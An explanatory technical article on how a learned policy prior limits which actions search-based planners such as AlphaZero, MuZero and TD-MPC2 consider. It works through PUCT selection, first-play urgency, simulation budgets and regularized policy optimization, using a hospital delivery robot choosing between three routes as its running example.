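# How policy priors constrain which actions a search-based planner considers

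## Planners that score what a learned policy proposes

Search-based planners, including chess engines and many robot controllers, compare possible courses of action before committing to one. They generate candidates, which may be single actions or whole sequences, and score them against an explicit objective, such as winning the game or arriving quickly. In older programs, a fixed rule supplied the candidates, often every legal move. In the game-playing programs AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, and in the robot controller TD-MPC2, a learned policy supplies many of the candidates. This policy is a neural network that has learned from earlier games or trials which actions tend to be worth considering.

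When such a policy guides a search, its distribution over actions is called a policy prior. Like a prior probability in Bayesian statistics, which is set before the evidence is seen, the distribution exists before the search starts. The planner uses it to choose which actions to examine, but does not update it by Bayes' rule as the search proceeds, so the analogy is loose.

### A robot with three routes

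Suppose a hospital delivery robot has to carry medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. The state is everything that matters for the robot's decision, such as where it is and which doors are shut. An action is something it can do next, such as turning left at a junction. The reward is a number that follows each action and measures how well things are going. Here it is minus one for every second of travel, so the quickest route earns the highest total. A model predicts the next state and the reward, which lets the planner try out a route without moving the robot. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state, which here is minus the number of seconds left to reach the ward.

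Suppose a robot can take three routes to its destination, and engineers trained its policy on recorded trips by human drivers, who mostly kept to the main corridor and hardly ever used the tunnel.

| Route | Travel time | Policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 60 seconds | 0.80 |
| Courtyard | 50 seconds | 0.18 |
| Service tunnel | 40 seconds | 0.02 |

By the explicit objective the tunnel is best. Whether the robot takes it depends on how the planner searches.

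One method is tree search. The root of the tree is the current state. Nodes represent states, and edges represent the actions that lead from one state to the next (Czech, Korus and Kersting, 2020, *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*). AlphaZero and its relatives grow the tree gradually through simulations. Each simulation is one pass from the root to a new leaf and back, and the number of simulations is the search budget.

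The other method, common in robotics, is model predictive control. The planner looks for a good sequence of actions over a short horizon of H steps, carries out only the first action, and then plans afresh from wherever it has ended up. With a learned model, the score of a sequence is

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H V(z_H),$$

where R is the predicted reward for taking action a in state z, γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and V is the terminal value: the value function's estimate of everything after the horizon. The last term matters a good deal. If the hospital robot plans only ten seconds ahead, every route has cost ten seconds by then and all three look alike. Add the remaining times (50, 40 and 30 seconds) and the tunnel comes out ahead. Robots outside the lecture room have this problem too. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical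 Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) treats the short-sightedness of controllers with short horizons, and its remedy is a learned value function that scores the waypoints along a path as well as its end.

### Exhaustive search and guided search

The split between generating and scoring is much older than neural networks. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the pairing of a search function with an evaluation function to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and finds the same design in Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The classic search function, minimax, tries every move, every reply to every move, and so on down to some depth. It then scores the positions at the bottom and passes the scores back up, assuming that each player picks what is best for them. With w moves per position and a depth of d, it has to score w^d positions. Plaat explains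 that minimax tries every move because one that looks harmless may lead to an attack many moves later.

Alpha-beta pruning, the standard refinement of exhaustive minimax search, gives the same answer as full minimax without having to visit every position. It skips a branch once it has proved that the branch cannot change the result. Plaat calculates that, in the best case, examining a thousand leaves of a million-leaf tree is enough to establish the value of the root.

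A learned policy cannot prove that a branch is safe to skip. It steers the search away from a branch because similar branches have seldom led to good results, which is usually a good bet. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, had already dropped the requirement for proof by sampling the tree and, in Plaat's words, "deliberately missing moves". Conventional engines do not always require proof either. Stockfish, a leading chess program, also uses rules of thumb to cut short its search of unpromising lines.

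### Why planners need a prior

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 35 legal moves per position in chess and about 250 in Go, with typical game lengths of 80 and 150 moves. A full tree for Go would therefore hold around 250^150 sequences, a number with some 360 digits. Even four moves ahead, there are about 3.9 billion sequences. The paper's program, AlphaGo, used a value network to reduce the depth of the search by judging positions without playing them out, and a policy network to reduce its breadth by picking out the moves worth searching.

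Real search budgets are far smaller than these figures. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games. Go has 362 possible actions on a full-size board, counting the pass, so an even spread would give each action about two simulations, enough to evaluate the move and one reply.

A planner cannot list every action for a robot with continuous controls, because each joint can take any angle in a range. Limiting each joint to a few settings can still leave too many actions to list. In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) controlled simulated humanoids with 21 and with 56 action dimensions. With just three settings per dimension, the 21-dimension humanoid would have more than ten billion possible actions at each time step.

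*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) shows how much a selective search can achieve. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero lost no games while examining 80 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The paper credits the neural network, which focused the search on the most promising variations. That explanation is plausible, but the match does not isolate the effect of the prior, because AlphaZero also judged positions with a learned value function and ran on different hardware.

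### From AlphaGo to MuZero, and from trajectory sampling to TD-MPC2

AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in March 2016, learned its policy prior from human games. AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play instead, and AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and shogi, using one network to output both move probabilities and a value. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which did not need the rules of the game because it learned its own model of what follows from each action. A parallel line of work came from control engineering. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) samples many action sequences, scores them with a model and averages the best. On its own, it accounts for outcomes only up to its planning horizon. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) called such planning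 ultimately local unless a value function adds information from further away. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) introduced TD-MPC, which learns the model and terminal value together and adds a policy that contributes some of the sampled sequences. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) made the method robust enough to handle 104 control tasks with one set of hyperparameters. Several variants have followed. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) describes this family as using a learned actor to propose future plans and a learned critic to score them, much the same division of roles as in AlphaZero.

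Silver and colleagues trained two policies for AlphaGo. One predicted the moves of human experts. The other started from the same network and was trained further by playing to win, after which it beat the first in more than 80% of their games. Yet the weaker, human-trained policy worked better as the prior in AlphaGo's search. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because people choose a "diverse beam of promising moves", whereas training to win concentrates on the single best move. Proposing moves well, which is what a planner needs from its prior, is evidently a different skill from playing well.

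### Three ways in which the prior constrains the planner

On the mildest interpretation, a prior only saves time, because the search would eventually have reached the same decision without it. The hospital robot example shows when this is true and when it isn't.

A planner may miss an action because the policy prior never generates it. Suppose the planner draws five routes at random from the prior and scores only those. The chance that the tunnel is missing from all five draws is 0.98^5, or about 90%. If the sample contains the other two routes, the planner correctly chooses the courtyard over the slower one, since it takes 50 seconds rather than 60. Spending more computing time on the same five draws would not help. Only new draws can add the tunnel, and even with fifty draws it is missing in 36% of cases. Sampled MuZero, the system of Hubert and colleagues, has a similar limit because each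 node of its tree receives only a small sample of the possible actions. TD-MPC2 is less restricted because only a fraction of its action sequences come from the prior.

A planner can also miss the tunnel when it is on the list, if the budget runs out first. Suppose the planner examines all known routes in order of their prior probability and has time for two before the robot has to move. It simulates the main corridor, then the courtyard, and stops. The robot behaves as it did before, but this time a faster processor or more planning time would let it find the tunnel. Standard MuZero has every action available in its tree, but Hubert and colleagues note that with few simulations it visits only the moves to which the prior gives high probability. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on the video game Ms. Pacman with six simulations per move, fewer than the number of actions, so some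 actions went unexamined at every move. MuZero still learned an effective policy, although larger budgets gave much better scores. How much a small budget hurts a planner depends on how often it leaves out the good action.

Finally, the planner may score an action but still give it less weight. If the robot's planner simulates all three routes correctly and then adds a bonus of 30 times the prior probability to each score, the main corridor rises from −60 to −36, the courtyard from −50 to −44.6, and the tunnel from −40 to only −39.4. The robot takes the main corridor, the slowest of the three, even though its travel times are correct. With a multiplier below about 25.6, it would have taken the tunnel. AlphaGo's search uses a similar bonus, proportional to the prior, but the bonus for a move shrinks each time the search visits that move. The prior's influence therefore weakens as simulations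 accumulate, but it still affects the decision because AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most often, and the bonus influenced those visits.

Real planners combine these effects, and sometimes strengthen one while weakening another. Hubert and colleagues point out that if Sampled MuZero samples actions directly from the policy, the search receives mostly high-probability actions but treats them almost evenly. Sampling from a flatter distribution gives unlikely actions a better chance of entering the tree, but the correction for the sampling then makes the search favour probable actions more strongly, so the unlikely ones tend to get fewer simulations once there.

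### What is left for the objective to decide

The simplest planner picks

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in C} J(a),$$

where J is the score under the explicit objective and C is the candidate set, the actions or sequences that the planner actually scores. If J is accurate, the chosen action is at least as good as everything else in C. The formula is silent about whatever lies outside.

This can make it hard to steer the system by changing its objective. Suppose the hospital decides that delay matters ten times as much as it had thought, and changes the reward to match. If the sample contains only the corridor and the courtyard, their scores fall to −600 and −500, and the robot still crosses the courtyard. Retraining the policy to raise the tunnel's probability from 0.02 to 0.20 has a much larger effect, reducing the chance of missing it in five draws from 90% to 33% without any change to the objective.

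A prior limits which actions a planner considers, but the objective may have helped shape that prior. AlphaGo's prior network learned only to predict the moves of human experts, who were trying to win. AlphaZero's network learns to imitate the output of its own search, a form of distillation, so what the search finds by scoring moves can shape which moves later searches consider. This training can't reinforce an action for its merits if the search never tries it.

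The prior determines which candidates the planner considers, and the planner picks the one that scores best on the explicit objective. Which of the two decides behaviour depends on how much of the objective the prior already reflects and, where it doesn't reflect it, on how far the search can depart from the prior.

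## How the prior allocates search in AlphaZero and MuZero

In AlphaZero, the policy prior affects the search through one formula, which selects the branch each simulation follows. AlphaZero never plays a move that the formula has not selected at least once. How freely the search can depart from the prior on a given move therefore depends first on how many simulations run before the formula selects that move. That number depends on the move's prior, the constant that weights the prior, and the value the program assigns to untried moves.

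### One simulation

Before the first simulation, the network supplies the priors and a value for the current position, the root of the tree.

Each simulation begins with selection. At every position in the tree, the program computes a score for each move and follows the move with the highest score, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. Expansion adds this position as a new node, with an edge for every legal move. Each edge stores a visit count N, which starts at zero, a mean value Q and a prior P. Evaluation uses a single call to the network to get the priors for the new edges and a value v for the new position. If the game is over at that position, the program uses the exact result given by the rules instead.

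Backup then carries v along the path to the root, switching between the two players' points of view at each level. Every edge on the path updates its running average and its count:

$$Q \leftarrow \frac{N Q + v}{N + 1}, \qquad N \leftarrow N + 1.$$

A move's search value is the average of the values returned by its visits, so if nine visits average 0.50 and the tenth returns 0.70, the search value rises to 0.52. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, whereas minimax passes the largest error up to the root. However, one excellent continuation barely raises the average until the search has visited it many times.

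### The PUCT rule

The score used in selection comes from a rule known as PUCT. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, the documentation of an open-source chess program with the same design, expands the name as "Predictive Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees". For an action a in state s, the score is

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Q(s,a) is the search value, the average of the value estimates v from simulations that took action a in state s. It reflects the explicit objective because v estimates the outcome of the game. The remaining terms form a bonus added to Q(s,a). P(s,a) is the prior, which the network computes once, when the node enters the tree. N(s) counts visits to the state, and N(s,a) counts how often the search has taken the action from that state. The constant c sets the weight of the prior relative to the search value.

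An action with no visits has a bonus of c P √N(s), which grows as the search visits the alternatives. Visiting the action reduces its bonus to half that amount after one visit and a third after two. When two actions have equal search values, the rule keeps their bonuses about equal, so their visit counts end up roughly proportional to their priors.

In AlphaZero and MuZero, c is not quite constant. It follows

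$$c(s) = 1.25 + \log\frac{N(s) + 19652 + 1}{19652},$$

which gives about 1.29 after 800 visits, 1.66 after 10,000 and 3.06 after 100,000. The growth hardly matters in a short search, but in a long one it gives neglected actions a considerable push. Charles University's *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021), a set of lecture slides, points out that the values 1.25 and 19,652 appeared "without any supporting experiments".

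In the hospital robot example, suppose each simulation returns a route's exact travel time, on a scale where 60 seconds counts as 0 and 40 seconds as 1. Unvisited routes start at 0, and c stays at 1.25. The main corridor, with its prior of 0.80, gets the first four simulations. The fifth goes to the courtyard, whose value of 0.5 immediately puts it in the lead. The tunnel has a prior of 0.02, so its bonus is 0.025 √N. This bonus must exceed 0.5 before the search tries the tunnel, which happens at about simulation 420.

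### Choosing the move

After its simulations, AlphaZero, like AlphaGo, chooses a move by visit counts at the root rather than search values. In match play it takes the most visited move, and in training it draws a move at random in proportion to the visits. In DeepMind's search code, reproduced in erenon's *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero* (2018), the random draw applies only to the first 30 moves of a game. MuZero's Atari agent draws throughout the game, with probabilities proportional to N^(1/T), where N is the action's visit count. Schrittwieser and colleagues lower the temperature T from 1 to 0.5 and then 0.25 during training. If one action has 600 visits and another has 200, this raises the chance of choosing the first from 75% to 90% and then to almost 99%.

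Choosing the most visited move protects the program against a move whose high average rests on one or two lucky evaluations. It also means that a good move needs more than a first visit to be chosen. If the hospital robot stops after 500 simulations, it crosses the courtyard, which has about 380 visits to the tunnel's 80 or so, even though the search has already shown that the tunnel is faster. The tunnel's visit count catches up with the courtyard's only at around simulation 800.

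### What changes in MuZero

MuZero runs the same steps without a simulator of the game. One learned function turns past observations into a hidden state, a second takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and a reward, and a third outputs the prior and the value. The hidden state only has to support good predictions of rewards, values and policies, so it need not resemble a real board or screen. Since rewards can arrive before the leaf, the backup adds the discounted rewards along the path to the discounted value of the leaf.

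AlphaZero also uses the rules to remove illegal moves at every node, while MuZero does this only at the root. Below the root, only a low prior keeps MuZero's search away from illegal moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network quickly learns not to propose actions that never occur in its training games. MuZero's search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network should keep predicting the same value.

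The third change concerns Q. Board-game values fit between 0 and 1, but Atari scores have no fixed limit, and a gap of several hundred points would swamp any bonus of ordinary size. MuZero therefore rescales:

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - \min Q}{\max Q - \min Q},$$

where the minimum and maximum run over all values found in the tree so far. This saves tuning c for each game. It also means that the prior's weight depends on the spread of values in the current tree. If all the values lie close together, rescaling stretches small differences until they count as much as large ones.

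### When an unlikely action gets its first visit

Consider a node where an action with prior p has no visits. Its score is its default value plus c p √N. The leading action's score is its search value plus its own bonus, and if it has taken nearly all the visits, that bonus has shrunk to about c P/√N, where P is the leader's prior. Let D be the gap between the leader's search value and the unvisited action's default value. Ignoring the leader's small bonus, the unvisited action moves ahead when

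$$c\,p\,\sqrt{N} > D, \qquad \text{that is, at} \qquad N \approx \left(\frac{D}{c\,p}\right)^2.$$

With a value gap D = 0.2, a prior p = 0.001 and c fixed at 1.25, the search first visits the action after about 25,600 simulations. With AlphaZero's c, which grows during the search, the first visit comes after about 13,000. When c is fixed, the number of simulations needed is proportional to (D/p)², so halving the prior or doubling the gap quadruples it.

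As long as the gap stays at D, the formula gives the earliest possible time for the visit, regardless of the other actions. The leader's bonus delays the visit by up to a tenth in these two cases, and by more when N is small.

In the computer-go mailing list thread *mini-max with Policy and Value network*, a contributor worried that an AlphaGo-style search is "100% blind to something the policy network doesn't see". This is a fair description when a move has a prior of 0.001 and the search stops after 800 simulations, but it is too strong for a long search, because the bonus of an unvisited move keeps growing.

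### The value of an action before its first visit

The derivation depends heavily on D, which in turn depends on a value the programmer must supply for actions with no visits, because they have no average. Go programmers call this value first play urgency, or FPU. The same contributor complained that the AlphaGo paper did not address it.

First play urgency (FPU), the value a search assigns to moves it hasn't tried yet, is older than AlphaGo. According to *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search*, early Monte Carlo tree search tried every move once before comparing any of them, and FPU improved on this. The search still tries every move first if the FPU is high, but it can return to a good move as soon as it finds one if the FPU is low.

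Programs assign different values to unvisited moves, and the same number can mean different things on different scales. *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* reports that AlphaGo uses zero, which is an even game on its scale from −1 to 1. The AlphaZero pseudocode that erenon copied also returns zero for an unvisited move, but there zero is a loss, because the backup turns a value v into 1 − v for the other player and the scale therefore runs from 0 to 1. Czech and colleagues also treat unvisited moves as losses, which are −1 on their scale. They double the starting value of c to 2.5 because their values span twice the range. Only the ratio of D to c affects the first visit, so the wider range and the larger c offset each other, at least until c begins to grow.

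The choice matters a great deal. Suppose the leading move has a search value of 0.6 on the 0-to-1 scale and a prior of 0.9, and an alternative has a prior of 0.001. With AlphaZero's growing c, and counting the leader's own bonus, the alternative waits this long:

| Default value of the unvisited move | Gap D | First visit after about |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (0) | 0.6 | 55,000 simulations |
| Draw (0.5) | 0.1 | 6,000 simulations |
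| Value of the parent position (about 0.6) | 0 | 900 simulations |

In the last row, the two moves have equal search values, so the bonuses alone determine which one is selected. The search first visits the alternative when N reaches the ratio of the two priors. Even with this favorable default, a search of 800 simulations never visits the move.

A fixed default has the opposite fault when the player to move is losing. If every explored move is worth 0.3 and unvisited moves count as draws, then D is negative, and the search tries one poor move after another because each untried move looks better than those already explored. *What the FPU?* (2024), a blog post on the problem, estimates that a default of zero wastes over 200 of a total of 400 to 800 playouts on half the moves in the tree. The post also argues that a default of zero contradicts the value the network has just estimated for the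 position, which is supposed to reflect the values of the moves available there. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) and KataGo, a Go program, start from the parent's value and adjust it. Lc0 reduces it, so an untried move counts as somewhat worse than the position it starts from. A reduction of 0.2 would give roughly the D of the first example.

For MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues start each new edge at Q = 0 but don't explain whether that zero applies before or after rescaling. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) gives DeepMind's code for a later variant that handles games of chance. That code applies the zero after rescaling, so an untried action is scored as low as the worst value anywhere in the tree. In the hospital robot example, the courtyard is the best route in the tree until a simulation tries the tunnel, so under this convention the courtyard counts as 1 instead of 0.5.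 This doubles D and delays the first visit to the tunnel from about simulation 420 to about 1,600.

### The published budgets

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero with 800 simulations per move, the number MuZero later used in board games. In Atari, MuZero used only 50, which Schrittwieser and colleagues considered sufficient because Atari has far fewer actions. Mononofu lists 100 simulations for the number puzzle 2048 and 1,600 for backgammon.

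Match play allows many more simulations. At 80,000 positions a second, AlphaZero could run about 4.8 million simulations in the minute it had for each move against Stockfish. In one Go experiment, Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to ten seconds. Since 800 simulations take a tenth of a second, ten seconds is enough for about 80,000 at the same speed.

Solving the first-visit formula for the prior gives the lowest prior an action can have and still be visited at least once. The figures below again assume D = 0.2 and the growing c.

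| Search | Simulations per move | No visit for priors below |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero, Atari | 50 | 2.3% |
| Stochastic MuZero, 2048 | 100 | 1.6% |
| AlphaZero and MuZero, board-game training | 800 | 0.55% |
| Stochastic MuZero, backgammon | 1,600 | 0.38% |
| MuZero, Go, ten seconds | about 80,000 | 0.025% |
| AlphaZero, chess match | about 4.8 million | 0.0014% |

In Go, with 362 possible actions, the average prior is 0.28%. In a training search, a move with that prior goes unvisited if another move's estimated value is 0.2 higher. The noise that AlphaZero adds to the priors during training can help such moves get visited, but only at the root. At match speed, AlphaZero runs 13,000 simulations in about a sixth of a second, so a move with a prior of 0.001 is first visited almost immediately. The prior therefore excludes many moves from the training searches but hardly any root moves from the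 searches in the matches against Stockfish.

MuZero's search can exclude actions in Atari even though the console has at most 18. If MuZero's default value is the worst in the tree and the leading action is at the top of the rescaled range, D is 1, and 50 simulations exclude every action with a prior under about 11%. An even spread over 18 actions would give each a prior of 5.6%, which is well above 2.3% but below 11%.

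Schrittwieser and colleagues found that giving the trained MuZero network more simulations raised its average Atari score only slightly, and that the score levelled off at around 100 simulations. In Go, MuZero kept improving up to the longest searches they tried. They suspect that the learned model is less accurate in Atari. If so, visiting more actions there adds more wrong evaluations to the search.

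### Two unlikely moves in a row

The root receives the full budget of 4.8 million simulations. Nodes further down receive only the visits that pass through them, so the effect of low priors compounds with depth.

Suppose a plan needs two moves, each with a prior of 0.01, and the first looks 0.2 worse than the leading move until the search has found the second. On its own, the first move is within reach, with a first visit after about 250 simulations. For the second move to get a visit, the node after the first must collect about 250 visits of its own. Those come slowly. After k − 1 visits, an action's bonus is c p √N / k, so an action that stays D behind the leader gets its kth visit at about

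$$N \approx \left(\frac{k D}{c\,p}\right)^2 = k^2 \left(\frac{D}{c\,p}\right)^2.$$

The tenth visit takes a hundred times as many simulations as the first. With c fixed at 1.25, the search takes almost 17 million simulations at the root to make the roughly 250 visits needed for the second move. With AlphaZero's growing c, it takes about 950,000, which is still more than a thousand times the training budget. A two-player game requires even more simulations, because the opponent replies between the two moves and the visits spread over the possible replies.

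The value function can reduce the search needed to find such a plan. If the network assigns a high value to the position after the first move, the gap in estimated value shrinks or disappears, and the search visits that move more often long before it reaches the second one. The search risks missing plans that both network outputs get wrong, with a low prior on each move and a low value for the position in between. Averaging adds to the problem because the results of the first visits to the second move are averaged with hundreds of earlier low values.

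### What an unlimited budget guarantees

With unlimited simulations, the most visited action would be the one with the best search value, whatever the prior. The bonus of an unvisited action grows without limit, so the search eventually visits every action with a prior above zero and keeps returning to it. An action that remains worse than the leader gets visits in proportion to c √N, a shrinking share of the total. In MuZero, the action with the best search value is the best according to the learned model, but it may not be the best in the real game.

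Schrittwieser and colleagues say their method is based on an approach that converges to the optimal policy, or to the minimax value in two-player games. They cite a result for UCT, an earlier rule that uses no prior and has a different bonus, proportional to √(log N(s) / N(s,a)). Weichart (2025) writes in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that nobody has presented a complete proof connecting PUCT to the theory behind UCT, and that researchers generally assume its inventors arrived at it by experiment. Other researchers gave a justification for PUCT after its invention, showing that it tracks the solution of a regularized optimization problem.

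The rule that PUCT adapts did come with a proof. Rosin (2009), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, considered a gambler facing many slot machines, or arms, with a predictor that gives each arm i a weight M_i before play starts. On trial t, his rule pulls the arm with the highest

$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{3 \log t}{2 s_i}} - \frac{2}{M_i}\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{t}},$$

where x̄_i is the arm's average payoff, between 0 and 1, and s_i is the number of times the gambler has pulled it. An untried arm counts as paying 1, the maximum, and gets no middle term. Rosin's default is thus as optimistic as AlphaZero's is pessimistic, and the prior acts through a penalty that fades with time instead of a bonus that grows. The penalty is still severe. On trial 800, an arm with weight 0.001 loses about 183 points on a scale where payoffs stop at 1. Rosin proved that over n trials his rule never pulls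 an arm whose weight is below M/(1.61√n), where M is the weight of any other arm. With a favourite at 0.9 and 800 trials, that excludes every arm under 2%.

Rosin also proved a limit on regret, the total payoff lost compared with pulling the best arm every time. Over n trials, regret is at most 17 √(n log n) divided by the best arm's weight. Each trial can lose at most 1, so the limit is informative only when it is below n. For a best arm with weight 0.001, that takes about 6.5 billion trials. Rosin notes that the constant 17 is loose, so the number of trials needed may be far lower, but even with a constant of 1 it would be more than ten million.

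## What the tree search in effect maximizes

The first-visit formula shows when the search first tries an unlikely action, but not how the search divides its visits among the actions. That division matters because AlphaZero chooses its moves from it and trains its network to imitate it. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) showed that the division approximates the solution of a specific optimization problem.

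### A price for leaving the prior

Let y be a possible policy at one position, with a probability y(a) for each action. The visits approximate the y that maximizes

$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P, y).$$

The sum is the average search value of an action drawn from y. On its own, it would put all the probability on the action with the highest search value. The other term is a penalty for moving away from the prior P. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

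$$\mathrm{KL}(P, y) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{y(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero when y equals the prior, and it grows without limit as y takes probability away from an action the prior favours. The multiplier λ sets the price of each unit of divergence:

$$\lambda = \frac{c\,\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N},$$

where |A| is the number of actions, N is the number of visits to the position and c is the constant from PUCT. This price rises until there have been as many visits as there are actions, then falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N. With AlphaZero's growing c, λ is about 0.03 after a training search of 800 simulations in Go, and about 0.003 after 4.8 million simulations in a chess match.

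The solution has a simple form:

$$\bar{y}(a) = \frac{\lambda\,P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}.$$

The number α is the same for every action and makes the probabilities sum to one. It lies between the largest value of Q(a) + λP(a) and λ plus the largest Q(a), so a program can find it by repeatedly halving that interval.

Rearranging the solution shows why PUCT approaches it. For every action,

$$Q(a) + \lambda\,\frac{P(a)}{\bar{y}(a)} = \alpha.$$

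If y(a) is the action's share of the visits, the left side is its PUCT score. (Grill and colleagues define the share as (1 + N(a)) / (|A| + N), which adds one visit to each action to avoid dividing by zero.) All actions therefore have the same PUCT score at the exact solution. Each visit lowers the bonus of the highest-scoring action, so the scores tend to move closer together.

Grill and colleagues proved that whenever PUCT selects an action, the action's share of the visits is no greater than its share in the exact solution. They also proved that if the exact solution stays fixed during the search, no action's visit share differs from it by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). With 800 simulations, this bound is about a tenth of a percentage point for two actions but 31 percentage points for Go's 362 actions, which guarantees very little. In a real search, the exact solution shifts as λ changes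 and the value estimates improve.

### An example with two actions

Suppose a position has two actions. The policy prior gives the first a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.01, but the second is better, with a search value of 0.6 against 0.5. With c = 1.25, the exact solution gives the better action these shares:

| Simulations | λ | Share with a prior of 0.01 | Share with a prior of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
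| 50 | 0.170 | 2.35% | 0% |
| 200 | 0.088 | 17% | 12% |
| 400 | 0.062 | 39% | 38% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 57% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 88% | 87% |

At around 150 simulations, λ falls below 0.1, the gap between the two search values. Until then, the penalty for moving away from the prior outweighs the gain from choosing the better action, so the solution stays close to the prior. After that, the better action's probability rises quickly, even though the prior gave it only 1%.

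These figures take both search values as given. A real search has to visit the better action to find that its value is 0.6. If untried actions start at zero, as in AlphaZero's published pseudocode, the first visit comes only after about 1,800 simulations. At 800 simulations, the better action therefore has no visits, although the theory assigns it 57% of the weight. If untried actions start at the value of the parent position, the first visit comes after about 100 simulations. By 800 simulations, the better action has about 450 visits, close to the theory's 57%.

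### Why an action with zero prior stays out

The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a prior of exactly zero on the better action. By the usual convention, an action with zero prior adds nothing to the KL divergence, whatever its probability under y. Choosing the better action therefore increases the divergence only by taking probability from the other action. In this example, the better action's share is 1 − λ/0.1 once λ falls below 0.1, and zero until then. After 800 simulations it gets 56%, only a percentage point less than with a prior of 0.01.

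The regularized problem therefore doesn't exclude an action just because its prior is zero. But Grill and colleagues' proofs that PUCT tracks the solution assume that every prior is positive, and the search behaves differently when one is zero. The action gets no bonus, however long the search runs, so its score never rises above its default value. If that default is a loss, any other action with a positive search value scores higher. The search then never tries the zero-prior action, so the formula keeps using the default value instead of the action's actual value of 0.6.

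If the search has already estimated an action's value, a low prior only reduces that action's weight, and a larger value gap or more simulations will overcome the low prior. An unvisited action with a prior of zero needs a higher default value or another source of value estimates.

### Using the exact solution instead of visit counts

Since visit counts only approximate the solution, Grill and colleagues tried replacing them with the exact solution. They expected this to help most when simulations are scarce. With five simulations, for example, each action's share of the visits has to be a multiple of 20%. Visit counts are also slow to reflect new search values, which the exact solution uses immediately.

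The hospital robot's search first tries the tunnel at about simulation 420. That single visit reveals the true travel time and raises the tunnel's weight in the exact solution from 0.2% to 93%, but the visit counts don't favour the tunnel until around simulation 800. The sudden change is correct in this case because the simulated travel times are exact. With a noisy value network, one evaluation that is too high could cause the same jump, and visit counts guard against that risk.

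The modified program used the exact solution to choose moves, train the policy prior and select branches inside the tree. For branch selection, it drew actions at random from the solution instead of taking the action with the highest PUCT score. Even an unlikely action then has some chance of a visit in each simulation, as long as its prior is positive. By a rough calculation, random selection would give the hospital robot an even chance of trying the tunnel within the first 100 simulations.

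Grill and colleagues compared the modified program with a scaled-down MuZero on Ms. Pacman and repeated each training run with eight random seeds. With 50 simulations per move, the modified program did only slightly better. With five simulations, both did worse, but the modified program learned faster and reached a clearly higher score. The difference largely disappeared from about 24 simulations upward. Grill and colleagues had tuned the settings for MuZero on this game and did not retune them for the modified program, so the comparison, if anything, favoured MuZero.

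Grill and colleagues also tested the changes separately. With five simulations, most of the gain came from training the prior on the exact solution. Five simulations can visit at most five actions, and training on visit counts gives every other action a target of zero, even if it is good. The exact solution gives those actions some weight, although it relies on a default for their values. With 50 simulations, using the solution for training or for choosing moves made no noticeable difference, and nearly all the remaining gain came from random selection inside the tree. They suggest this is because nodes deep in the tree receive few simulations even when the root receives many.

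On four simulated robot tasks, the final scores were mixed:

| Task | MuZero | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 925 | 941 |
| Walker Stand | 959 | 951 |
| Walker Run | 533 | 644 |
| Cheetah Run | 887 | 882 |

Only Walker Run shows a large difference, and each score averages just three training runs. The exact solution has its clearest advantage at very small budgets.

### Bonuses that depend on how much the results vary

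Once PUCT had been linked to an optimization problem, researchers could derive other selection rules by changing the problem. Weichart turned this into a general procedure. It takes an exploration bonus that has no prior, finds the corresponding penalty, rewrites that penalty as a divergence from the prior, and derives the new selection rule from the result.

He applied the procedure to a bonus that uses the spread of an action's past results. One of the resulting rules, PUCT-V, gives each action the score

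$$Q(a) + c_1\,P(a)\,\sigma(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)} + c_2\,P(a)\,\frac{\log N}{1 + N(a)},$$

where σ(a) is the standard deviation of the values returned by simulations that took action a. The search spends more visits on actions with erratic results and fewer on those whose results barely change. In the corresponding optimization problem, the price of leaving the prior depends partly on how noisy each action is.

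The prior still multiplies both bonus terms, so an action with a prior of zero gets no bonus. Actions with small positive priors may wait even longer for a first visit than under PUCT. An untried action has no results from which to calculate the spread σ, and if σ starts at zero, the remaining bonus term grows only with log N. In the earlier example of an action with a prior of 0.001 and a value gap of 0.2, PUCT with a fixed c first visits the action after about 25,600 simulations. PUCT-V with c₂ = 3, the value in the bonus that Weichart started from, would need more than 10^28. An implementation can avoid this delay by giving untried actions a positive starting spread.

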